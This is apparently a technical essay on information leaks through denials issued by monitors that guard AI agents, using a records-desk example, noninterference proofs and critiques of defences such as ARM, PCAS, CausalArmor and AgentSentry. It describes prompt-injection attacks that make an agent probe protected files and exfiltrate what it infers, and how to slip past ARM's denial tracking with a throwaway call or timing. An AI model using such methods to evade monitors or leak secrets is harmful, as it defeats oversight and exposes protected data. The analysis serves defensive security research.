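Even if every answer passes the test, information can escape through parts of a system that nobody designed to carry it. Butler Lampson called these parts "covert channels" in a 1973 note on the confinement problem, the problem of stopping a program from passing on the data it works with. Lunt and colleagues describe a program with access to secret data that locks a file to signal a 1 and unlocks it to signal a 0. A program without clearance can't read the secret data directly, but it can learn each bit by checking whether the file is locked.

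The desk's limit of three denials a day works like such a lock. The registrar's agent sets the lock by using up the denials, and the clerk's agent learns whether it is set by asking for an open file. Checking only the denials that the registrar's agent receives would miss the problem, because that agent already knows the secret. The limit violates local respect, a condition in the unwinding proof, because the denied calls change a count that later affects the clerk's agent.

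The remedy is to keep separate counters, so that denials to the registrar's agent never affect the clerk's. This requires duplication, as in SeaView, which separates its users in a similar way and needs at least one running copy of the database server for every level of secrecy in use. Separate counters also weaken the limit, since an attacker who can act at several levels gets three attempts at each.

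Delays are harder to find because they may not appear in the rules. Sandhu and Jajodia distinguish leaks that follow from a system's design, which occur in every version of it, from leaks that depend on how a particular version was built. A rejected insert that reveals a hidden row comes from the design. But even if the design is sound, a monitor that denies every lookup in a closed section can leak if it searches the drawer first to complete its own records, because the search takes longer when there is a file to find.

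A language model has no clock, so it won't detect the delay unless something in its context shows the time. The observer might still detect it, because a slower denial delays the next notice. The monitor could hold back every answer until the slowest possible search would have finished, but then every lookup would take that long. Where the rules permit, it is better for the monitor to decide without opening the drawer.

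The US government's standards for secure computers did not require developers to eliminate every covert channel. Blaustein and colleagues note that the standards include guidelines on how fast an acceptable channel may be. Noninterference allows no channel, however slow. If the observer can time the notices, the function `out` must include the time, and even a slight delay that depends on the secret violates the requirement. A proof that omits time from `out` does not rule out leaks through timing.

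## When the agent's next call depends on the last denial

When a denial reveals a secret to an agent, the observer learns something only if the agent's later visible calls depend on the denial. They do at the records desk, where the clerk's agent posts "please apply in person" after a denial and "No file on Lind" after an empty lookup. One might object to this under either of two policies.

- Policy A: the secret must make no difference to what the observer sees.
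- Policy B: a denied call must have the same effect as no call.

Policy A is noninterference, with the sealed files as the secret. Policy B is the common assumption that once the monitor has blocked an action, it is as if the agent had never tried it. It makes no reference to secrets. Neither policy implies the other, though B may seem to guarantee A because a call with no effect can't leak anything.

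### Deleting the denied calls

Policy B needs a purge that deletes denied calls instead of one party's calls. The definition and proof below are original, though they resemble Goguen and Meseguer's conditional noninterference, whose purge can delete unauthorised commands.

The monitor's decision may depend on the machine's state, so the purge has to follow the machine as it runs. Let kept(s, w) be the sequence of calls in w that the monitor allows when the machine starts in state s. If w is empty, so is kept(s, w). If a sequence starts with user u's call c and continues with w, then

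- kept(s, (u, c) w) = kept(do(s, u, c), w) if the monitor denies c in state s
- kept(s, (u, c) w) = (u, c) kept(do(s, u, c), w) if the monitor allows it

Now suppose that a denial leaves the machine unchanged, so do(s, u, c) = s whenever the monitor denies c in state s. Then for every s and w,

run(s, w) = run(s, kept(s, w))

The proof is by induction on the length of w. The empty sequence has nothing to delete. Suppose the claim holds for sequences of length n, and put one more call (u, c) in front of such a sequence w.

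If the monitor denies c, the machine stays in s and then runs w, so it ends in run(s, w). By the induction hypothesis, this equals run(s, kept(s, w)), and kept(s, w) is what remains of the longer sequence after the purge.

If the monitor allows c, the purge keeps the call, so the machine moves to do(s, u, c) with or without the purge. The induction hypothesis then applies to w, starting from do(s, u, c).

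The machine therefore ends in the same state with or without the denied calls, and every user sees the same output. The monitor's own records must also stay unchanged, which rules out the desk's limit of three denials a day. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) likewise requires the monitor to deny injected calls without changing its state. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) similarly requires that a protected system stay unchanged when an agent submits a request. Such conditions can be checked without knowing how the agent chooses its requests.

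*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also starts from a fixed list of proposed actions, which the monitor filters. The paper proves that the actions that run comply with the contract whatever the agent's internal policy, but this doesn't limit what people can infer from those actions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly for its own theorem, which limits an agent's effects. Limiting effects is strictly weaker than noninterference, and a system that has to keep secrets also needs information-flow labels.

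### Adding the agent to the machine

The proof treats w as fixed. Consider an agent that posts "denied" whenever the monitor denies a lookup. In one run, its calls are

lookup(Lind), post("denied")

The purge deletes the lookup but keeps the post, even though the agent would not have made that post without the lookup, because it would have had no denial to report. The notice board therefore shows "denied" either way, and policy B appears to hold.

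To capture this, the agent has to be part of the machine. The state is then a pair (m, h), where m is the state of the monitor and tools and h is the model's context. A denied call c leaves m alone but adds text to h:

(m, h) → (m, h followed by c and "denied")

The proof no longer applies because the state has changed. Policy B is also false for the larger machine, since the agent that posts "denied" is a counterexample.

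Some monitors nevertheless ignore denied calls when checking later ones. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that traces how secret or untrusted data might have influenced a proposed call. It records denied calls but leaves them out of the graph it searches for such influence. This is reasonable for the tools, because a denied call never runs them, but not for the model, because the denial becomes part of its input and can affect its next call.

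### Three things that could have happened instead

Policy B compares a denied call with "no call", but it isn't obvious what the agent would have done without the call. Chinaei defines a leak through a denial partly by whether the agent would have behaved differently if the denied action had not occurred, or if the agent had not observed the denial. These are two separate comparisons, and one could also compare the denial with what would have happened if the monitor had allowed the call.

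Two of these comparisons need further assumptions. A deterministic model with context h always makes the same call, so a run in which it never attempts the lookup requires different instructions or tools. An agent that never sees a denial would repeat the call, so a program that hides the denial has to return something neutral, such as "done".

Suppose Lind has a sealed file, and compare three invented agents. All of them post "Enquiry received" if they make no lookup.

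- The reporting agent posts "denied" after a denial and otherwise posts what it found. If it is told only "done", it posts "Enquiry received".
- The default agent does the same, except that it also posts "Enquiry received" after a denial.
- The uniform agent posts "Enquiry checked" after any lookup, whatever the result.

| What happens | Reporting agent posts | Default agent posts | Uniform agent posts |
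|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup denied | "denied" | "Enquiry received" | "Enquiry checked" |
| Lookup never attempted | "Enquiry received" | "Enquiry received" | "Enquiry received" |
| Lookup allowed | "Lind has a file" | "Lind has a file" | "Enquiry checked" |
| Lookup denied, agent told "done" | "Enquiry received" | "Enquiry received" | "Enquiry checked" |
| Lind has no file, record-dependent rule | "No file on Lind" | "No file on Lind" | "Enquiry checked" |

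The default agent satisfies policy B when a denied lookup is compared with one never attempted or with a denial the agent doesn't see, but not when it is compared with an allowed lookup. The uniform agent fails only the comparison with a lookup never attempted. The reporting agent fails all three comparisons.

The bottom row tests policy A by changing the secret instead of the call. Under the record-dependent rule, the default agent leaks the secret even though its denied lookup has the same effect as no lookup. The notice board shows "No file on Lind" when Lind has no file and "Enquiry received" when he has a sealed one. The uniform agent fails one version of policy B but keeps the secret. Under the published rule, the monitor denies the lookup whether or not Lind has a sealed file, so all three agents satisfy policy A, including the one that posts "denied".

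Dongol gives an example in which the agent already has the secret. An injected instruction makes it fetch a permitted newsletter if the secret is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden request, so it has no effect, as policy B requires. But anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns the secret.

### Is policy B worth wanting?

Policy B should hold for the monitor and the tools. A denied payment should move no money, and a denied deletion should delete nothing. Applied to the whole agent, however, the policy would forbid much of what makes denials useful. If the monitor blocks an exchange of goods because the customer hasn't confirmed it, the agent should ask the customer to confirm, and that request is an effect of the denial.

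In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recover from denials. They ran five small and medium-sized models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a monitor whose decision procedure they had proved correct. In one condition, agents learned only that the call had not been carried out. In the other, they also learned which rule applied and received a hint.

| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
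|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The gain in completed tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the largest model did worse with feedback. Recoveries were rare in both conditions. Since the agents saw a denial either way, the experiment doesn't show how they would do if they saw none. It suggests that more informative denials prevent many useless calls, but it is weaker evidence that they help agents complete more tasks.

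Policy B is more attractive for calls that an attacker has injected, which ideally would have no effect on anything. If a stranger's letter provokes a denial and the agent then abandons the clerk's task, the attacker has disrupted the desk without getting any call past the monitor. But the monitor can't reliably tell which calls came from the letter, and hiding every denial would also hide those caused by the agent's own mistakes.

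Policy A is the right requirement, at least for secrets. It lets the agent react to a denial in any way that doesn't depend on the secret.

### When no strategy can leak

A strategy is a rule for choosing each call based on the answers received so far. A deterministic model with fixed instructions follows a strategy, but that strategy is usually far too complicated to write down, so a useful proof has to cover every possible strategy.

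Suppose the monitor, the tools and the notice board form a deterministic machine, and the agent doesn't know the secret at the start. If each fixed sequence of calls produces the same answers for the agent and the same output for the observer whatever the secret is, then no strategy can leak the secret to the observer.

The proof, also original, compares two runs of the same strategy, one with secret z and one with secret z′. The agent starts both runs with the same context, so it makes the same first call. Suppose the first n calls and answers match. Then the contexts match, so the agent makes the same next call in both runs. Both runs now consist of the same n + 1 calls, so by assumption the machine gives the same next answer. By induction, the agent makes the same calls throughout, and by assumption the observer sees the same output.

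The proof places no limit on how the agent reacts to denials. The agent may rephrase the request, try another tool, complain in public or give up, and it does the same in both runs because it has read the same text in both. The proof does require every answer to pass the test for a harmless denial. The published rule meets this condition, but the record-dependent rule fails it at the first lookup of Lind.

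If the agent already knows the secret, as the registrar's agent does, its context may depend on the secret from the start, and so may its calls. The machine must then meet a stronger condition, that the observer sees the same output for any two sequences of the agent's calls. An agent that can post anything on the notice board will always violate this condition, but one that can only look up files might not.

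Even for such an agent, checking fixed input sequences is enough if the machine is deterministic. Clark and Hunt (2008) prove in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that a deterministic program that is secure when its users' inputs are fixed in advance is also secure when users choose each input in response to earlier outputs. This holds because a deterministic strategy and a deterministic program together produce only one run. If the program receives the inputs from that run as a fixed list, the observer sees the same output. Any information that leaks under a strategy therefore also leaks under some fixed list.

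Users who may stop are an exception. According to *Securing interactive programs* (2012), earlier work assumed that users always supply the next input, and a program that is secure under this assumption can still leak whether an input arrived. Agents do stop, sometimes because of a denial. If the desk held back its notices until the registrar's agent made another call, that agent could send a signal by not making one. An analyst can handle this by treating "stop" as another call.

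### A machine that leaks only to a strategy

Random answers change the picture. In 1990 Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson described a machine that is secure against every fixed sequence of inputs but not against a user who reacts. In each round, it

1. picks a random bit x and shows it to the user,
2. takes a bit y from the user,
3. shows the observer x XOR y, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

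Suppose the user holds a secret bit z. If the user fixes y in advance, the observer sees 0 or 1 with equal probability and learns nothing about y. But the user sees x before choosing y, and can therefore choose y = x XOR z. The observer then sees

x XOR (x XOR z) = z

| Secret z | Random x | User sends y = x XOR z | Observer sees x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
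| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The user can send one bit a round without error, even though the observer never learns x or y. In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong (2006) conclude that security has to protect the user's strategy, not just the inputs. They also show that the machine becomes secure if it no longer shows x to the user. Clark and Hunt make a smaller change that is also secure. Their machine shows x after it has taken y, so the user learns x too late to use it.

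*The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) defines the two requirements precisely. Nondeducibility on inputs requires that anything the observer might see be compatible with every sequence of secret inputs of the same length. Nondeducibility on strategies requires that the set of things the observer might see be the same whichever strategy the user follows. The second requirement implies the first, because a fixed sequence of inputs is a strategy that doesn't depend on what the user sees. The first doesn't imply the second, since Wittbold and Johnson's machine meets only the first.

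For machines with finitely many states, Cassez and colleagues prove that checking nondeducibility on inputs is PSPACE-complete and checking nondeducibility on strategies is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the check on strategies may therefore need memory exponential in the size of the machine. Checking a version of the unwinding conditions takes only polynomial time and guarantees both requirements, but it rejects some machines that satisfy them. These checks cover every strategy, so an analyst can apply them to a model of the monitor and tools without analysing the language model.

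O'Neill and colleagues prove that a label check designed for programs without interaction also blocks these leaks through strategies. The check marks y as secret because y comes from the user, so x XOR y is also secret and can't go to the observer. For the same reason, the check rejects the harmless version in which the user never sees x.

### Passing on a secret without knowing it

In Wittbold and Johnson's example, the user leaks on purpose, but Clark and Hunt describe a case, due to David Sands, in which the user leaks a secret by accident. Alice gives a website her credit card number. The site encrypts the number and gives it back to her as a "special offer" code to enter later. When she enters a code, the site decrypts it and sends the result to Bob. Whatever Bob receives is compatible with every possible sequence of inputs from Alice, so the site passes the test on inputs. But if Alice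 enters the code she was given, Bob gets her card number.

A denial could cause the same problem, as this original example at the records desk shows. Let z be 1 if Lind has a sealed file and 0 otherwise. The desk picks a random bit x and publishes x XOR z on the notice board as an encrypted record. When the clerk's agent looks up Lind, the monitor denies the call and gives x as a reference number. The agent has instructions to quote reference numbers in its replies, so it posts x on the board. Anyone reading the board can then XOR the two bits to recover z.

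The agent never knew the secret, and the denial gave it no information about Lind, since x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either case. The encrypted record alone also reveals nothing, but the denial and the record together reveal the secret. With a random machine, the agent's answers and the observer's output must therefore be independent of the secret jointly, not just individually.

The guarantee holds again under a stronger condition. After any given history of calls, answers and observer outputs, the joint probabilities of the next answer and output must be the same for every secret. The probability of a whole run is then the product of the probability of each agent call, which depends only on the agent's context, and the probability of each machine response. None of these probabilities depends on the secret, so the probability of the run doesn't either.

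### Models that sample

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a definition that covers only which outputs an observer might see is too weak. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a secret number. If the number is even, the program outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. If it is odd, the probabilities are reversed. Both outputs are always possible, but an observer who thought even and odd equally likely can be 99% sure which it is after seeing one output.

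Noninterference for a sampling agent therefore has to compare probabilities. Li and colleagues define it for a model behind a monitor. If only the secret changes, the probability distribution of what leaves the system may shift by a distance of at most δ. With δ = 0, this is exact noninterference. Suppose the distance is total variation, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Then with δ = 0.01 and two equally likely secrets, an observer who sees one run can guess the right one at most 50.5% of the time. Li and colleagues use the definition as a standard for comparison and don't claim that their system meets it. They also point out that a finite number of runs can't conclusively show a violation, whereas two runs can for a deterministic machine.

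Randomness in the model alone does little harm. The program could draw all the random numbers the model will need before the run starts, independently of the secret. Once these are fixed, the model follows a deterministic strategy. If the machine is deterministic and no such strategy can leak the secret, a random choice among them can't leak it either. Clark and Hunt prove that considering deterministic strategies is enough, even when the program makes random choices.

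But fixing the random numbers doesn't turn the model into a fixed list of calls, because the model still reacts to what it reads. Dongol's proofs cover a model that obeys injected instructions on a preset schedule, and a random model whose choices depend on neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses. Dongol's fixed plan can branch on whether a call failed, but Dongol leaves for future work a model that uses denials to decide when to obey an injection.

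Randomness in the monitor is more dangerous, because the agent can see its results. The deterministic proof doesn't cover a monitor that is a sampling language model. Such a monitor doesn't necessarily leak, but a proof would have to establish the joint condition on answers and outputs, and nobody can do that by inspecting the model's weights.

Randomness also hides nothing from an observer who can predict it. If the observer knew x, even the safe version of Wittbold and Johnson's machine would reveal y. O'Neill and colleagues therefore distinguish choices with known probabilities from choices left unspecified, and require the system to be secure however those unspecified choices turn out.

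### Four premises

For a deterministic agent, the conflict with policy A comes down to four premises. This argument is original, though it does little more than apply the definition to the agent loop. For some pair of secrets, with everything else the same:

1. The monitor's answer to some call depends on which secret is true.
2. The agent perceives the difference.
3. The agent's later calls differ because of what it perceived.
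4. The observer sees the difference in those calls.

If all four premises are true, the observer sees different things under the two secrets, so the system violates noninterference regardless of the monitor, model or proof technique. A system can satisfy policy A only if at least one premise is false for each pair of secrets.

All four premises must be about the same pair. An agent may react strongly to denials in general and still not leak the secret, if the denials it reacts to don't depend on the secret.

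| Premise | How to make it false | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer depends on the secret | Decide and word every denial from public information | The monitor also denies harmless calls |
| 2. The agent perceives the difference | Return the same answer in both cases | The answer may be false, or too vague to help the agent |
| 3. Later calls differ | Fix the later calls in advance | The agent can't adapt to the denial |
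| 4. The observer sees the difference | Keep the agent's later calls out of the observer's sight, whatever the answer | The agent can't publish anything afterwards |

The desk has to block the agent's posts whatever the answer. Suppose it follows the record-dependent rule and blocks them only after a denial. A notice then goes up if Lind has no file but not if he has a sealed one, so an observer who expects a notice can tell the difference. Ending the run has the same weakness. Although the model never receives the denial, the program reacts to it by making no more calls. These remedies work only if the observer can't learn anything from a missing notice.

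Other approaches leave all four premises true and weaken policy A instead. A designer can allow the observer to learn certain things from a denial, or accept any leak that would also occur with an agent that ignores injected instructions.

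## Recording denials as causes of later calls

A monitor that can't make its denials harmless could record them and treat the agent's later actions as suspect. Chinaei proposes this as a defence against "causality laundering". In this attack, an attacker injects instructions that make the agent try a protected action. When the monitor denies the action, the agent infers something from the denial and sends the inference out in a call that looks harmless.

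In Chinaei's main example, the agent requests /etc/shadow, where Linux systems keep hashed passwords. The monitor denies the request, and the agent then emails the attacker the words "shadow file exists". No earlier call returned those words, so labels that follow returned data, such as those of Costa and colleagues, provide no basis for blocking the email.

### The definition and its variants

The definition uses a provenance graph, a diagram of a session in which nodes stand for calls and data and arrows show what came from what. An attack occurs when

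1. the monitor denies an action a_d,
2. a later action a_s has an observable side effect,
3. no path through data that tools returned connects a_d to a_s,
4. the denial of a_d causally influences whether a_s happens or what it contains, so the agent would have behaved differently if a_d had not occurred or if the agent had not observed its denial.

None of the four clauses mentions a secret, so all four can be satisfied when nothing leaks. This happens under the published rule, for example, when the clerk's agent posts "please apply in person" after a denied lookup of Lind. Clauses 2 and 4 require that the agent react to the denial and that someone can see the reaction, but they don't require the monitor's answer to depend on the secret, which is the first of the four premises needed for a violation of noninterference.

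Chinaei distinguishes three variants. The /etc/shadow example is "denial inference exfiltration", in which one denied probe reveals one fact. In "multi-probe fingerprinting", the agent tries many files or addresses and sends out the pattern of allowed and denied calls. Ten probes can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so the pattern can reveal far more than any single answer. In "laundered composition", the agent puts a harmless call between the denial and the call that leaks it, for example by using a calculator to turn the denial into a number that it then sends in a message.

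### How ARM tracks denials

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) sits between the agent and its tools and passes each call through four layers of checks. A denial by any layer is final. The first layer applies fixed limits, such as a list of protected file paths. The second uses the provenance graph. The third applies limits derived from each tool's description of its inputs, and the fourth applies the operator's rules.

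The graph has nodes for calls, the data they return, individual fields within that data, and denied actions. Ordinary arrows run from a call to its results and from those results to later calls that use them. ARM adds a "counterfactual edge", an arrow from a denied action to the next call. Nobody can see whether the model's reasoning depended on the denial, so ARM assumes it did because the call came after the denial.

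The closest earlier system is PCAS, described in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). It also checks proposed actions against a graph of messages, calls and results. The agent receives feedback about a denied action, but the action adds no node to the graph, so a rule can't refer to the denial. Palumbo and colleagues leave counterfactual causality for future versions.

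ARM also gives data one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, these are tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, user input and system instructions. A call *c* is only as trustworthy as the least trusted data it descends from:

MinTrust(*c*) = the lowest trust level among all data with a path to *c*

When the agent proposes a call, Algorithm 1 in Chinaei's paper works as follows:

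1. Create a node *c* for the call.
2. Draw an arrow to *c* from each data item that the call uses.
3. If the call follows a denial, draw a counterfactual edge from the denied action to *c*.
4. Run the four layers. The graph layer denies *c* if MinTrust(*c*) is below a threshold, by default "trusted tool output", or if any path to *c* contains a counterfactual edge.
5. If any layer denied the call, add a denied-action node.

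Chinaei proves that untrusted data can't lead to an allowed call without passing at least one check. The theorem assumes that every call goes through ARM. It doesn't guarantee that ARM decides correctly, since a monitor that examined every call and then allowed it would also satisfy the theorem.

ARM is meant to stop untrusted data from triggering unauthorised actions and to block direct flows of secret data to unauthorised destinations. Chinaei doesn't claim that it achieves full noninterference. ARM doesn't cover every implicit flow, in which information can be inferred from timing or from which actions a program takes. Chinaei considers it impractical to track all such flows when the model's reasoning is opaque.

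### What the evaluation covers

Chinaei built three scenarios by hand and ran each against ARM and a baseline that differed from ARM only in the provenance layer. The baseline searches the history of earlier calls for each argument of a call and passes the call if it finds the argument there.

| What happens first | Final call | Baseline | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor denies a read of /etc/shadow | Email saying "shadow file exists" | allowed | denied |
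| A formatting tool rewords an untrusted email about a payment | Email with the reworded text | allowed | denied |
| A tool returns a contact with a trusted name and an untrusted address | Email to that address | allowed | denied |

Each scenario was designed to need one feature that ARM has and the baseline lacks. The results therefore show that the features work as intended, but not how often they would help in practice. Chinaei calls the baseline intentionally minimal and says that it does not stand in for full systems such as PCAS. The baseline may be weaker than its description suggests. It allowed the two calls whose arguments appeared in the history, but it also allowed the email about the shadow file, whose text did not appear there, so it isn't clear what it would have blocked.

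ARM took less than a millisecond per decision. Chinaei also wrote 45 unit tests, 34 of the graph and 11 of the whole engine, including some legitimate calls. The evaluation used no language model, so it doesn't show how often ARM would block harmless calls or how often real agents would carry out the attack. Chinaei acknowledges the need for larger tests with frontier models.

### A denial that says nothing about the file

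In the first scenario, the denial comes from ARM's first layer, which compares the requested path with a list of protected patterns. /etc/shadow is on the list, so ARM denies the request without checking the disk. It would return the same denial if the file didn't exist.

The agent has learned nothing about whether the file exists, by the test for harmless denials, because on a computer without the file it would get the same denial and send the same email. The email's claim, "Shadow file exists", would then be false. The claim is a guess, and reading it gives no one more reason to believe that the file exists. The denial does reveal that the path is on the protected list, which would matter if the list were secret.

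According to Chinaei, the attack works because an agent can infer that the file exists when it gets "permission denied" rather than "file not found". This would work against a monitor that looked for the file first and gave a different answer if it was missing. ARM's path check works like the published rule at the records desk, while Chinaei assumes something closer to the record-dependent rule.

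In Chinaei's scenario, the denial influences the email without giving the agent any information about the file. Blocking the email may still be sensible, because an agent that obeys an attacker's instructions may later do something worse. But that is a reason to distrust the injected instructions, and it would apply equally if the agent had never attempted the read.

### The call after the next one

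Algorithm 1 adds a denied-action node after every denial, including denials by the graph layer. Suppose the desk denies lookup(Lind). The next call receives a counterfactual edge, so ARM denies it. This second denial adds another denied-action node, which gives the third call a counterfactual edge too. By induction, ARM denies every later call in the session, regardless of what the call does.

This is hard to reconcile with Chinaei's statement that ARM can miss delayed chains, in which the agent transforms what it inferred over several calls before sending it out. If no call after the first denial runs, the agent can't complete such a chain. The statement would make sense if denials by the graph layer left no mark. The two readings give different results for an agent that looks up Lind, then requests an open file on someone called Berg, and then tries to post what it inferred:

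| The agent's call | Every denial marks the next call | Graph-layer denials leave no mark |
|---|---|---|
| lookup(Lind) | denied by the desk's rule | denied by the desk's rule |
| lookup(Berg) | denied because of its edge | denied because of its edge |
| post("Lind has a sealed file") | denied because of its edge | allowed |

The second reading lets an attacker defeat the mark by having the agent make one throwaway call before the call the attacker wants. Under the first reading, one mistaken denial disables the agent for the rest of the session. About a tenth of Claude Code sessions at Gusto include a denial, so the first reading could cut short about a tenth of the sessions there.

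Both readings block the first call after a denial, which is often the agent's attempt to fix the problem that caused it. In tests of FORGE, a later version of PCAS, Palumbo and colleagues required agents to obtain approval before requesting data on drug labels. The monitor blocked 40 requests over 15 trials. After a block, the agent read the feedback, registered for approval and tried again. All 15 trials ended with the correct answer. ARM would have denied the registration because it came immediately after a denial.

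Chinaei acknowledges both kinds of error and defends the rule on practical grounds. Attackers who use prompt injection often send the information out soon after the probe, so watching the next call should catch the most common attacks. Chinaei also suggests adjustable time windows, and notes that greater precision would require a causal model of the agent or selective reruns, which would sacrifice the speed and predictability of ARM's decisions. The argument about timing is reasonable for attackers who don't know how ARM works, but a guarantee also has to cover those who do, and they can choose when to send the information.

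### The notice that never appears

Even without these difficulties, marking only denials has the weakness noted earlier that a missing notice can reveal the secret if the desk blocks posts only after a denial. The table shows what happens to the reporting agent and the uniform agent when a desk with the record-dependent rule adds ARM's edges.

| Agent | Denials marked? | Notice if Lind has a sealed file | Notice if Lind has no file |
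|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | no | "denied" | "No file on Lind" |
| Reporting | yes | none | "No file on Lind" |
| Uniform | no | "Enquiry checked" | "Enquiry checked" |
| Uniform | yes | none | "Enquiry checked" |

Marking doesn't stop the reporting agent from leaking the secret, and it creates a leak in the uniform agent. The uniform agent's notice used to be the same whether or not Lind had a sealed file, but with marking it appears only if Lind has none.

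An attacker who injected the instructions knows which message to expect, so they are in a good position to notice if it doesn't arrive. Man and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who can see whether an action took effect learns the monitor's decision, even if the monitor gives no reason for it.

The leak arises because ARM marks only one outcome of the lookup, so whether the post carries a mark depends on the secret. This is an implicit flow, which Chinaei traces to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976. Suppose a program sets a public variable to 1 if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it at 0. Marking the variable as secret whenever the program changes it doesn't help when the bit is 0, because the variable then stays unmarked and its value reveals the bit.

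Blocking the post whether the earlier call was allowed or denied would remove the leak. Chinaei doesn't propose this, though multi-probe fingerprinting already relies on allowed calls as well as denied ones. Chinaei's general reply is that the edges are enough to detect the usual sequence of a probe followed by a message, but not every leak through denials.

### Cause and information

To explain why a denial counts as a cause, Chinaei draws on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation. In Chinaei's summary, the denied action a_d causes the later action a_s if a_s would not have happened, or would have had different content, had a_d not occurred. Noninterference is also about what would have happened otherwise, but it changes the secret instead of the denied action. The four premises for a violation follow this chain:

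secret → monitor's answer → model's context → later call → what the observer sees

Chinaei's fourth clause leaves out the first arrow and starts with a change to the denied call or to the agent's view of the denial. Either of the two can therefore hold when the other does not.

A denial can influence a notice without revealing anything about the secret. For example, when the reporting agent posts "denied" under the published rule, the denial causes the notice, but the secret affects neither.

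A notice can also reveal the secret when no denial caused it, as the default agent's notices do under the record-dependent rule. If Lind has a sealed file, removing the denied lookup leaves the notice "Enquiry received" unchanged, so the fourth clause is false. If Lind has no file, the monitor denies nothing, but the notice "No file on Lind" still reveals that he has no sealed file.

Removing one event at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose an agent looks up Lind twice under the record-dependent rule and posts "sealed" if either lookup is denied. If Lind has a sealed file, the monitor denies both. If either denial were removed, the agent would still post "sealed" because of the other, so by the simple test neither denial caused the notice. Yet the agent would not have posted it if both lookups had been allowed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and more elaborate theories of causation,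 including Pearl's, are designed to handle it.

Defences against prompt injection face a similar problem, because outside content can influence an action without making it wrong. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases in which an agent took the same authorised action, such as a transfer to Alice. The cases in each pair differed only in whether a necessary detail, such as Alice's account number, came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored how much the action depended on the user's request and how much on outside content. In all 24 pairs, and with both scoring models, the action looked more like an attack when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one. Unauthorised actions still looked worse overall, so the score was useful evidence,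 but it did not show whether the user had authorised the action.

### Running the agent again

Some defences test influence directly, by changing part of the context and running a model again. In the method that Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, propose, the test begins when an agent proposes a sensitive action *Y*, such as sending a message. A smaller model then estimates how much each part *X* of the context *C* supports the action:

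Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

If an untrusted tool result supports the action more than the user's request does, CausalArmor removes the instructions from that result, hides the agent's later reasoning and asks the agent for a new action. It treats system instructions and policies as trusted and never removes them, so it wouldn't test a monitor's denial that was classed as trusted text. Kim, Parmar and colleagues also warn that attackers could spread their influence over several passages, which weakens the score of each one. For the agent with two denied lookups, a test that removes one denial at a time would weaken each denial's score in the same way.

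*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent each time a tool returns something, without running any more tools. It compares up to four versions, which use either the user's request or a fixed test question, and either the original suspect content or a copy cleaned of instructions. If the proposed action depends on the suspect content, AgentSentry cleans that content and lets the agent continue. None of the attacks in the main tests succeeded, and the system intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested CausalArmor with GPT-4o. It intervened in 58% of harmless tasks and still let an average of 12% of attacks succeed. Its designers had reported near-zero attack success with other models.

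Chinaei points out that neither system was designed to treat a denial as the suspect content. But a designer could extend the method by removing the denial from the context and rerunning the model to get its next call. Unlike ARM's edges, this would rule out calls that the denial didn't influence, though each test would require extra model runs.

Recording a denial as a cause of later calls would still not show whether a secret had leaked. If Lind has a sealed file, the desk's two rules produce the same session record, and the model behaves the same way under both when someone removes the denial and reruns it. A test that uses only the record and such reruns must therefore give the same result for both rules, although only the record-dependent rule leaks. To tell them apart, one has to know how the monitor would have answered if the drawer had been empty.

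## Ending the run when a call is denied

If the monitor ends the run when it denies a call, the agent can't react to the denial, but the absence of an expected notice can still reveal the secret. Many security proofs allow this leak because they use a weaker requirement that ignores whether a run finishes. The amount of information leaked depends on what the observer sees before the run ends and whether anyone can restart the run.

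### Ignoring unfinished runs

Termination-insensitive noninterference compares two runs of a deterministic program that start with the same public data but different secrets. If both runs finish, they must end with the same public data. If either run never finishes, the requirement holds automatically. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, give this example:

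1. If secret = 0, loop forever.
2. Set public to 0.

Every run that finishes sets public to 0, so the program passes. But anyone who can tell that the program is stuck learns that the secret is 0. A run of such a program reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

A run that a monitor stops also counts as unfinished. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) makes this explicit for programs that stop at a failed security check. The records desk can therefore satisfy the weaker requirement under the record-dependent rule if it ends the run at the first denial. If Lind has a sealed file, the run ends at the lookup. If he has none, the agent posts "No file on Lind". Only one of the two runs finishes, so there is no pair of finished runs to compare.

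The same is true of any deterministic agent that starts without the secret. Until a call is denied, every lookup in a closed section returns "no file", and every other answer is public. The agent therefore reads the same text and makes the same calls whatever is in the drawer, and the sealed files determine only where the run stops.

Designers accept the weaker requirement because the full one is hard to enforce. As Askarov and colleagues explain, a checker would have to either prove that a program always finishes or forbid every loop that depends on a secret. The equivalent for a monitor is to forbid every denial that depends on a secret.

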